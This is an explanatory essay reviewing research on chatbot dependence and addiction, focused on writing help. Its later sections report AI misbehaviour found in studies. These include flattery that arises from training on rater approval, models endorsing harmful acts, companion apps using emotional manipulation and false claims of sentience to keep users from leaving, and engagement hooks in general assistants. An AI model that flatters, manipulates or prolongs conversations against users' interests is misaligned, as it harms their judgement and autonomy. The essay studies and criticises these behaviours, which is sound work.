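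Shen and colleagues sorted the entries into three types. In escapist roleplay, people immerse themselves in fictional worlds that they create with a chatbot. In pseudosocial companionship, they treat it as a friend, a relative or a lover. In an epistemic rabbit hole, they ask it one question after another, often telling themselves that this is productive. The remaining 110 entries did not fit clearly into any type. The table shows how many entries of each type mentioned three of the symptoms.

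| Type | Entries | Chatbot dominates thoughts | Interferes with life | Failed attempts to cut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | 55 | 28 | 19 |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | 27 | 19 | 13 |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Only five people in the three groups said writing stories was what hooked them, although roleplay involves so much typing and storytelling that it may look like writing help. More were drawn by a favourite character or celebrity, or by escape from their problems, and 22 of the roleplayers had a history of daydreaming so heavily that it interfered with their lives. For some, the chatbot replaced writing. One person had written fan fiction for years but stopped because the conversations took up all their attention. Another still tried to write but thought their writing had got worse.

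Roleplayers who turned to substitutes, such as writing their own stories without a chatbot, drawing or another hobby, found them helpful in 18 of 19 reports. Simply trying to stop, often by deleting the app, helped 13 people across all types and failed to help 15.

Companionship is even less like writing help. Loneliness came up often in these accounts, and people missed affection when they stopped. Making real friends helped all four people in this group who reported trying it.

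Of the three groups, the rabbit hole is by far the smallest and the closest to ordinary use of ChatGPT at work, although its members were asking questions rather than drafting text. Shen and colleagues recorded no failed attempts to cut down in this group, but one member described trying to stop and finding it hard because they wanted to look things up. Elsewhere in the data, someone had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop, though it is unclear what they were using it for.

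Shen and colleagues attribute the attraction to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for very little effort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives the examples of a celebrity who is in love with you, a research assistant and a character from a book. A writing tool is most like the research assistant, which features least in the Reddit accounts.

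The study cannot show how common these symptoms are, because the researchers sought out people who thought they were addicted. The most common symptom was a chatbot dominating someone's thoughts, which research on social media has found to be a poor sign of a problem. Failed attempts to cut down are better evidence, and 45 of the 334 entries mentioned them. More people may have tried and failed to cut down but left it out of a short post.

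Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense, because people seldom said they needed more and more time to get the same effect. They suggest that tolerance might instead mean opening more conversations and using chatbots for more kinds of tasks. This symptom would be almost impossible to avoid, since people find new uses for any versatile tool.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Reddit posts by people who call themselves addicted are weak evidence about other users. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the person chose). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot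 and problematic use.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, reported more problematic use and saw less of other people. This is the best-known result, but time spent was not randomised. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, and a lonely person may well talk to it for longer.

The finding most relevant to writing tools is that, among heavy users, people assigned to non-personal topics tended to become more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Personal conversations tended to lower dependence but make people slightly lonelier. If these findings are right, people can become attached to a chatbot that does not act as a friend, and emotional and practical use are harder to separate than the Reddit accounts suggest.

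This result is weak evidence, though. The researchers assigned topics at random, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and those who chose to talk at length about a set, impersonal topic may differ from those who talked at length about whatever they liked. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so "heavy" use in this trial would be light for many office workers. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people became more dependent or lonelier than they would have been without it. The researchers also did not ask anyone to stop, which a test of control would require.

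In an observational companion study, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to look for signs of emotion in millions of conversations. Such signs were rare in most people's use and concentrated in a small group.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. It defined this as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people. The same share of the 1.2 billion users OpenAI now reports would be 1.8 million.

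The estimate depends on what people type, and it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in a low figure. It would also miss the people Hanna had in mind. A student who repeatedly vows to write her own essays, and gives in each time, might send ChatGPT only essay questions, and OpenAI would detect no affection in her messages.

### How questionnaires can find too many addicts

Surveys produce much higher figures. Sun and colleagues wrote questions to match the nine proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested them on 1,508 people in China and the United States. They kept the question that best represented each criterion and gave those nine to another 1,426 people. Between 5% and 10% fell into a group with problematic use.

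Sun and colleagues identified that group with a statistical method that sorts people by how similar their answers are. The method can pick out the people who answer "yes" most strongly, but it cannot establish that they are ill. It would presumably also find a high-scoring group among people with a harmless hobby, such as gardening. Sun and colleagues therefore write of problematic use rather than addiction. They also found that higher scores went with distress and trouble in everyday life, which would not be expected from a harmless hobby.

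They also report that the symptoms were connected in much the same way as those of gaming disorder. Some of that resemblance must come from the questions, since they took the criteria from gaming disorder.

A survey question can change meaning when researchers replace a drug or a game with a work tool. Someone who thinks about gambling throughout the working day probably has a problem. de Souza Santos and colleagues asked software professionals how often they had thought about using language models in their work and how often they had planned to use them more, and treated the answers as signs of dependence. But an engineer whose manager has told the team to adopt AI could truthfully answer "very often" to both without being dependent.

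Questions about withdrawal have the same weakness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research that interprets discomfort when people go without AI as evidence of a deep emotional bond. But the English teacher who gave up language models for four days became nervous because her work was taking too long. She might have felt much the same after losing another tool she relied on, such as her car.

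Even a good questionnaire will overestimate how common a rare problem is. Suppose that 1% of users have lost control, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 who have lost control and 495 of the 9,900 who have not. The measured rate would be nearly 6%, and fewer than one in six of the people flagged would have the problem. Nobody knows the error rates of the questionnaires about AI use, because there is no agreed diagnosis to check them against.

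Some psychologists think the problem is an artifact of the questionnaires meant to measure it. In a 2025 paper arguing that people are not becoming "AIholic", Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues found too little evidence that supposed ChatGPT addicts suffer harm or impairment. Sun and colleagues agree with much of this. They complain that earlier scales were built on the assumption that using AI leads to addiction, and often on samples that were too small.

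### People who say they are dependent

Two studies from 2026 compared people's answers to set questions with what they wrote in their own words, and found opposite mismatches.

De Souza Santos and colleagues asked 119 software professionals ten questions about signs of addiction to language models. On most of the questions, more than half answered "often" or "very often". Many said they had often planned to rely less on the models and failed to follow through, or felt restless when they could not use one. But they sounded calm when the researchers asked them to imagine arriving at work to find the tools gone. Forty-five expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. One would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A few called the prospect tedious, annoying or draining.

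De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that these people's use is habitual rather than compulsive. That is plausible, but their comments can't show it, because they were asked about losing the tools, not about trying to cut down. The flight attendants who feel no craving for most of a long flight are still addicted to nicotine, so a lack of craving while the tools are unavailable would not rule out addiction.

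Another reason to doubt the answers is that a clear majority of the professionals also said they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a language model to do their work. Perhaps they did, but it seems more likely that many read the questions loosely. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an error message instead of interrupting a colleague might answer "often" without having ignored anybody.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, found people who said they were dependent on chatbots but whose answers to the questionnaires did not indicate dependence. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. These 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others used one several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

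Milton and colleagues also asked all participants how much they agreed with statements from existing scales of AI dependence and addiction. The typical participant who described themselves as dependent strongly disagreed that losing access would be unbearable, and leaned towards disagreeing that they felt uneasy or upset when they could not use a chatbot. They even leaned towards disagreeing with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

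Milton and colleagues infer that the scales miss what dependence is like for young adults. It is also possible that the scales measure something close to addiction and that these people did not have it. In their own words, they mostly described dependence in the ordinary sense. One could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, and another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Several were afraid that their skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so this group resembles users of writing tools much more than the people on Reddit do.

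A few accounts come closer to a loss of control. One participant turned to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. Another leaned on AI to get through schoolwork and "just get it over with". These people act against their own better judgement. To call it addiction, one would need to know whether they had repeatedly tried to stop and what harm, if any, their use had done, since some were getting better grades.

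### Can a useful tool be addictive?

Sun and colleagues argue that practical overuse alone is not an addiction, because psychiatry recognises no such disorder. They point out that the DSM-5 lists no disorder for relying too heavily on a smartphone. They also cite research which found that the desire for escape or company helped to explain why people with mental health problems became dependent on AI, while practical motives and entertainment did not.

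The studies collected in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also link dependence or problematic use to loneliness, emotional attachment and treating the chatbot as a person. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a study in which people who depended on chatbots were more depressed and anxious overall, but those who used them mainly to find information reported better psychological outcomes. These findings are associations, and unhappy people may simply use chatbots differently.

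Still, Sun and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to infer addiction from heavy use, but it does not show that a useful tool can never cause addiction. Psychiatrists' manuals list only the disorders recognised so far, and gambling was a late addition to the addictions. Also, a nervous employee might begin by having ChatGPT polish important emails, then find herself unable to send any message until it has reassured her several times that the tone is right. Her purpose is still practical, but she now comes back for relief from anxiety. The people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first may have followed a similar path.

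In 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues published a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that addressed the emotional uses directly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, using strict definitions. To count as attached, a person had to want to stay close to the robot or chatbot, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. For behavioural addiction, they looked for loss of control, neglect of other priorities or persistence despite real harm.

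The 12 studies did not show attachment or addiction, but they did not rule out either one. Impram and colleagues did not aim to find every relevant study, and they had to reconstruct part of their search because the original records were lost. Several of the technologies they covered, such as animal-shaped care robots, have little in common with ChatGPT. The finding about attachment also matters less here than the one about addiction, because people can be attached to something without being addicted to it, as children are to their parents. Addiction can also occur without attachment, as when a gambler is addicted to a slot machine.

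*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reached a similar judgement on a larger body of work. It reviewed 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and related subjects, and rated six as moderate evidence and the other 16 as weaker. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete records of the search, so another reviewer might have chosen or rated the studies differently.

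The Reddit accounts make it likely that some people lose control over their use of roleplay and companion chatbots. No comparable evidence exists for writing help. None of these studies identifies people who repeatedly tried to stop using a chatbot for drafting, failed, and were seriously harmed. But the researchers mostly asked people to describe themselves at a single point in time, which is a poor way to find such people if they exist.

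### Testing self-control with money and limits

Economists have a stronger method, based on what people do. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used it in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They wanted to distinguish three reasons someone might spend two hours a day on apps like Instagram. The person might enjoy them that much, have formed a habit, or be unable to resist in the moment despite planning to use them less.

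To test whether the apps were habit-forming, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. If each day's use were an independent decision, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped, so the lasting difference suggests that using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. This is how Becker and Murphy define an addictive good.

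To look for self-control problems, the economists gave another random group an app that let them limit their own screen time, starting the next day. The app offered no reward, so people content with their use had no reason to set a limit that would restrict it. But most people set limits, and the group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. They apparently expected their preferences to reverse when temptation was near, as in the discounting example, and a limit let them decide beforehand.

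Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used these results to model how people would behave without temptation, and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This is higher than the 16% cut because the limits did not remove all temptation, and because each lapse in their model strengthens the habit, making another lapse more likely. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicts. Most of the people contributing to the figure were probably just spending more time on social media than they had planned.

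No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on AI tools. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes what may be the closest, a study of young adults in Bogotá. Under some conditions, the participants valued using AI tools more than money. This shows that the tools were attractive, but preferring ChatGPT to a small payment may be sensible if it saves an hour on an assignment.

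Researchers could learn more by offering a random half of a group of ChatGPT users a way to cap the next day's requests for drafts while leaving other uses open. If hardly anyone wanted a cap, the users would appear content with their reliance. If many people set one and wrote more by themselves as a result, some of their earlier use must have gone against their own plans. To find addiction, the researchers would then have to look for people who kept removing the cap and ask what harm they were suffering.

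An experiment that paid people to write without ChatGPT would be harder to interpret than one that paid them to stay off Instagram. If people kept using ChatGPT less after the payments stopped, they might have broken a habit, or three weeks of practice might have improved their writing so that they needed less help. Researchers would have to test their unaided writing before and after the three weeks to distinguish between these explanations.

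## Which features of the tools encourage reliance?

People may rely on a writing tool simply because it is useful, but some features can encourage them to use it more than its usefulness justifies. One such feature is flattery, which developers can introduce without meaning to.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may reply to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further on people's opinions of its replies.

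Developers first show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any reply, giving higher scores to the kind people chose. The language model then produces a great many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. People read few of these new replies, because the reward model scores them instead.

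The raters may choose a reply because it is correct or because it is pleasant to read, and the reward model learns to predict their choice whatever the reason.

Here is an invented example. A student asks a chatbot whether an essay is ready to hand in. Reply A points out a weak argument, and reply B praises the essay and mentions the weakness only vaguely. A has a correctness of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, while B has a correctness of 0.7 and an approval of 0.8. Suppose that

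reward = correctness + w × approval

where w is the weight that approval carries. A then scores 0.8 + 0.6w and B scores 0.7 + 0.8w. If approval counts for nothing, A wins by 0.1. B gains on A as w rises, and wins once w exceeds 0.5. Nobody chose flattery. The raters only had to enjoy praise, and w only had to end up a little too high. If the raters couldn't tell which reply was more correct, they would in effect give both the same score for correctness, and B would win with any w above zero.

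Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. When w is 1, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.5. Under the formula developers commonly use to relate scores to choices, this gap of 0.1 means raters would pick B about 52% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. In the standard version, full training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that began by giving A and B equally often would give B 88% of the time after training.

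Real reward models, which predict human preferences, make this kind of mistake. In a 2023 Anthropic study described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, these models often favoured a well-written reply that agreed with the misconception over a more accurate one. Users' ratings can add to the problem. OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its main safeguard against sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In the example, this weakening would amount to raising w.

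### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often models flatter and how flattery affects people. They gave 11 models descriptions of things people had done or were planning to do, and the models approved 49% more often than human advisers did. Some descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models sided with the person 51% of the time. Another set described deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models approved of 47% of these acts.

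That last figure covers only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and most replies did neither. A typical model gave a clear reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so outright approval made up only about a tenth of all replies. Some of the others may have implied approval, for example by helping without comment.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

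Participants who discussed a real quarrel with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where people had less at stake and knew only what the researchers had told them. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

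People also preferred the chatbot that approved of them. After discussing a real quarrel, they rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair.

The title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes too far, because Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back but did not observe whether they did. They also compared the sycophantic chatbot with a harshly disapproving one that few people would want to use again. Its instructions, given in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt could have kept more of its users, but the experiments did not include one. Cheng and colleagues explain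 that people often took neutral replies as approval.

If the results carry over to writing, they matter most when someone pastes in an angry email and asks whether it is fair. If the chatbot approves, that person would be more likely to send the email and to ask the chatbot again next time.

### Complete answers and offers of more

Chatbots usually give a finished answer immediately. When Chalkidis and Søgaard asked DeepSeek V3.2 to suggest a recipe, it gave a long, detailed answer without asking what the person liked or had in the kitchen. ChatGPT and Gemini did much the same. Such answers save time, but they leave the user with little to do except copy them. They also suit people who strongly prefer immediate rewards.

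Some evidence links this kind of help to misplaced trust. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial by Wiles and colleagues in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group staff worked on unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with AI did better, but they were worse at identifying the AI's limitations and more confident in its abilities, a combination likely to lead to overreliance. The trial compared having AI with not having it, so it can't show how much of this came from getting complete answers. A survey of more than 300 office workers by Lee and colleagues found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Workers said they thought critically mainly because they feared a bad outcome, such as legal trouble.

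Many replies also end with an offer to do something else, such as turning a cover letter into a shorter email. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who call this observation anecdotal, believe these offers are meant to keep the conversation going. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists replies that needlessly prolong an interaction among "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people against their own interests.

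An offer can be useful, though. Someone who needs the shorter email saves the trouble of asking for it, and someone who doesn't can ignore the offer. The clearest sign of a problem would be a tool leaving out part of what the user asked for and then offering to provide it.

Longer conversations don't necessarily mean better help. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports an A/B test of a shopping assistant, in which different customers got different versions. One version asked shoppers for more information before recommending anything. Its conversations were longer, as the developers intended, but any increase in sales was too small to distinguish from chance. Shoppers may still have received better recommendations, but the number of messages doesn't measure that.

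### Memory and a humanlike manner

A chatbot that remembers a user's job, projects and favourite phrases can write better drafts. It also becomes harder to leave, as a good accountant does, because a replacement would have to start from nothing.

A company can also use those memories to pressure people who want to leave. In 2025, users who tried to delete their accounts on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, saw a warning that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". Shen and colleagues quote the warning in their study of Reddit users.

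Most of the other evidence here on memory and personalisation comes from surveys. Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise Zhou and Zhang's survey of 529 members of Chinese online communities. People who found AI more personalised and more humanlike tended to be more absorbed in it and more attached to it, and attachment was the main predictor of addiction scores. But people who found it less humanlike could also score highly if they thought it intelligent and felt absorbed and attached. Zhou and Zhang nevertheless advised developers to strengthen these qualities. Marriott and Pitardi surveyed almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps and found higher addiction scores among those who saw the app as always available, agreeable, warm or sentient.

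Neither survey can establish cause and effect. People may come to see a chatbot as warm and humanlike because they are already attached to it.

In one of their studies of imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of tone by itself by writing each reply in both a warm, friendly style and a machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how people judged themselves or whether they wanted to use the chatbot again. The chatbot's approval had a strong effect in either style, so making it sound more like a machine would probably not make its flattery harmless.

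A humanlike manner may matter more in long, intimate conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied logs from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to send and receive them.

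### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The most blatant retention tactics come from companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would signal to the app that they are about to leave. People did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often after long conversations.

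The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user of six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies expressed hurt, some hinted at a secret, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion app evidently doesn't have to use them.

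To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The table shows what people did after each type of reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| "Grabbing" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
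| Pressure to answer a question | 1.5 | 55 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.9 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues report an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, a large multiple because people who got a polite farewell hardly stayed at all. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer, and they stayed out of curiosity. Some of the other tactics provoked angry replies, and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any tactic. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, even to a chatbot that had "grabbed" them.

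In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. The hint also carried little risk for the company. In a final experiment, the needy and coercive replies made readers more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The hint had no significant effect on either, although readers recognised it as somewhat manipulative.

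De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) calls it an open question whether the dynamics of companion apps carry over to an academic tool, but suggests they partly do.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, provide better evidence on general assistants. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies for flattery, pretended emotions and "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 used such a hook in 36% of the cases that tested for one. Across all the models, replies contained unwanted flattery in 54% of the relevant cases.

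These figures don't show how common the behaviour is, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had already provoked it in some model. They also concentrated on small talk and personal conversation rather than requests for drafts. The test shows that general assistants use hooks in some conversations, but it was not designed around goodbyes and does not show that they plead with people who try to leave. Of these tactics, the hint would transfer most easily to a writing tool. For example, a chatbot could finish a job application and then offer to reveal the one mistake most applicants make.

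### Are chatbots like slot machines?

Some critics say chatbots hook people the way slot machines do, with unpredictable rewards. The idea goes back to experiments in which B. F. Skinner and other psychologists fed animals for pressing a lever or pecking a disc. Animals that got food after an unpredictable number of responses responded quickly and kept going long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule.

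A chatbot's replies are also unpredictable. The same request may produce a dull draft and then an excellent one, and trying again takes one click. Shen and colleagues cite research that lists this unpredictability, along with notifications and agreeable replies, among the features that might encourage addictive use.

The comparison with slot machines is weak for most writing help. If a slot machine pays out on one spin in ten, the chance on the next spin is still one in ten after nine losses, so a losing streak gives the player no new reason to stop. After three bad drafts in a row, however, a user has reason to suspect that the request is unclear or the task is too hard for the chatbot, and can explain the task better or write the text alone.

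Most drafts are also at least usable. In the experiments, animals that had received food for every press gave up sooner once the food stopped, so a more reliable chatbot should be less like a slot machine. This fits badly with Shen and colleagues' own explanation, that people get hooked because a chatbot gives them exactly what they want. If they are right, the reward is powerful because it is dependable. De Freitas and colleagues likewise say that the goodbye tactics do not work through reward loops.

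The slot-machine theory is more plausible for someone who generates version after version of a love scene in the hope of a perfect one. Researchers could test the theory by giving each person one of two chatbots. Both would write equally good drafts on average, but the quality of one chatbot's drafts would vary more. If the theory is right, people with the more variable chatbot should keep asking for new versions for longer once they have one they can use.

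### Designs that reduce reliance

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots sometimes ask questions instead of giving a finished answer. They gave DeepSeek a short instruction to protect the user's thinking skills and repeated the recipe request. This time it asked questions that the user would need to check the fridge to answer. A writing tool could similarly ask a resident which objection to a car park matters most before drafting the letter.

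They also suggest rewarding such behaviour in training. In the invented example, suppose reply A gets an extra 0.25 for making the student think and reply B gets only 0.05. With w at 1, A scores 1.65 and B 1.55, so the more useful criticism scores higher even though the student enjoys it less. It is hard to measure how much a reply makes someone think, because a rater can easily recognise praise but can't see what a student learns.

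Chalkidis and Søgaard tried the instruction on three simple examples and did not test it on users. The closest test is the Turkish school trial, where safeguards in the tutoring version prevented most of the harm to learning. But students practising mathematics have a reason to accept hints, while an office worker with a report due might switch to a chatbot that writes it.

Questions also lengthen conversations, as the shopping assistant's did. A company that measures success by the number of messages could therefore add time-wasting questions and claim that they make people think.

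Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose that chatbots encourage people to stop using them. A "soft" version would suggest a break after a set time or when it noticed signs of overreliance. They expect the people who most need a break to ignore the suggestion, much as heavy smokers ignore the warnings on cigarette packets. A "hard" version would shut the chatbot down when the user reached a limit, which free plans already do to save money. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that some Claude models can end a conversation to protect their own supposed welfare, but no similar measure protects the user's.

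A fixed limit would treat a dyslexic solicitor who needs help with every letter they send the same as a student avoiding an essay. Limits that people set for themselves avoid this problem, and they reduced smartphone app use in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment. They may not work as well for a tool that people need for their jobs.

A third approach is to point out manipulation as it happens. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents an interface that flags hollow flattery, claims to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread, and topics the chatbot raises unprompted. Its designers wrote test conversations about planning a trip and preparing a presentation. General warnings failed to protect people from biased autocomplete, but a flag on a particular sentence could work better because the reader would know what to distrust.

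### A product that its maker can retune

The developer of a chatbot can change how it affects users, whereas a distiller can sell weaker whisky or use a plainer bottle but cannot change what alcohol does in the body.

The changes can be large. In tests by Huang and colleagues, xAI's Grok-3 broke the researchers' rules in 67.3% of checks, the worst result of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%, the best result. xAI could have trained it on the test messages, which were already public. But it also came first on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept secret, so the improvement probably isn't confined to the published test.

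Other companies' models changed less. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026, and the rates for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models stayed at around 60%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules more often than Grok-4.7, although they are more capable. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference.

A developer can also retune a chatbot in the other direction, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. Research on chatbots therefore goes out of date quickly. A careful study of nicotine from 1990 still applies today, but Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and people who open the same chatbots now are mostly using different models.

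## Do developers intend users to become dependent?

A developer can retune its chatbot, so it bears some responsibility for how the chatbot treats people. But the developer may not have intended every effect the chatbot has. A company might set out to make its users dependent, accept their dependence for the sake of another goal, or fail to foresee it.

### Goal, means, cost or accident

Suppose that some users of a writing tool become dependent on it. Each explanation of the developer's part in this would leave different evidence.

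| Dependence is | What the developer has in mind | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | It wants people to be unable to manage without the tool, whatever that earns | Efforts to make users dependent even when this loses money |
| A means to revenue | It makes people dependent so that they keep paying or keep seeing adverts | Staff choose a design because it makes users less able to leave or cope alone |
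| An accepted cost | It wants a popular or useful product, expects some users to become dependent, and goes ahead | Warnings reach the people who decide, and they release the product without a remedy |
| An accident | It does not expect dependence | Nobody warns of it beforehand, and the company is surprised and tries to fix it |

The serious accusation is that developers use dependence as a means to another end, such as revenue. Critics rarely accuse them of wanting dependence for its own sake, and a company has little use for a helpless customer who brings in no money.

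From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company uses dependence as a means to profit or merely accepts it as a side effect, since the company profits and users suffer either way. The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrated the difference in 1987 with two bomber pilots. One plans to bomb a school to terrify the enemy into surrender. The other plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. If someone evacuates the children overnight, the first pilot needs a new target, while the second is relieved. By the same reasoning, a company's reaction when its users become less dependent can help show whether it intended their dependence. A company that relied on it would try to restore it, while one that had merely accepted it would be glad of the change.

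Showing that a company intends users to become dependent requires evidence that it wanted people to come back even when doing so was bad for them, or wanted them to be unable to stay away. Evidence that it wanted customers to return is not enough, because ordinary businesses want that too.

Evidence of intent also depends on how a behaviour got into the product. Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", and somebody presumably wrote those words for that screen. Flattery in a chatbot's replies is weaker evidence, because training on approval can produce it without anyone asking for it.

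### The pusher and the false cure

The second half of Hanna's analogy compares OpenAI to New-Path, the company in Dick's novel that treats addicts and secretly makes the drug. Hanna concedes that New-Path hides what it does, whereas OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's limitations when it launched the chatbot. But the list covered problems such as wrong answers and wordiness, and left out cheating, addiction and damage to people's ability to think. Hanna infers that OpenAI wants to supply the most addictive chatbot while posing as the responsible citizen who might fix the trouble. He expected OpenAI to offer schools software for detecting chatbot text, free at first and expensive later, and students to find a way round each new version.

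OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company also had a much more accurate method, which hid a pattern in ChatGPT's choice of words, but had not released it. One reason was a survey in which nearly a third of users said the method would put them off ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave other reasons, including possible unfairness to people who are not native English speakers. OpenAI withheld the supposed cure rather than selling it as New-Path does, but the decision suggests that the fear of losing users influenced the company.

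OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks published in March 2023, warned that dependency on the model could hinder people from developing new skills or lead them to lose important ones. This weakens the charge that OpenAI hid the risk, but it also shows that the company considered deskilling possible when ChatGPT was less than four months old.

*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, accuses companies of giving chatbots away to make everyone dependent as quickly as possible, "akin to a drug pusher giving out free samples at the schoolyard", and of planning to profit later from advertising, data and licences. It also describes engagement as the highest priority in programming chatbots, but the only source it cites in that passage is a guide to measuring engagement for marketing campaigns, which can't establish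 what engineers at OpenAI put first.

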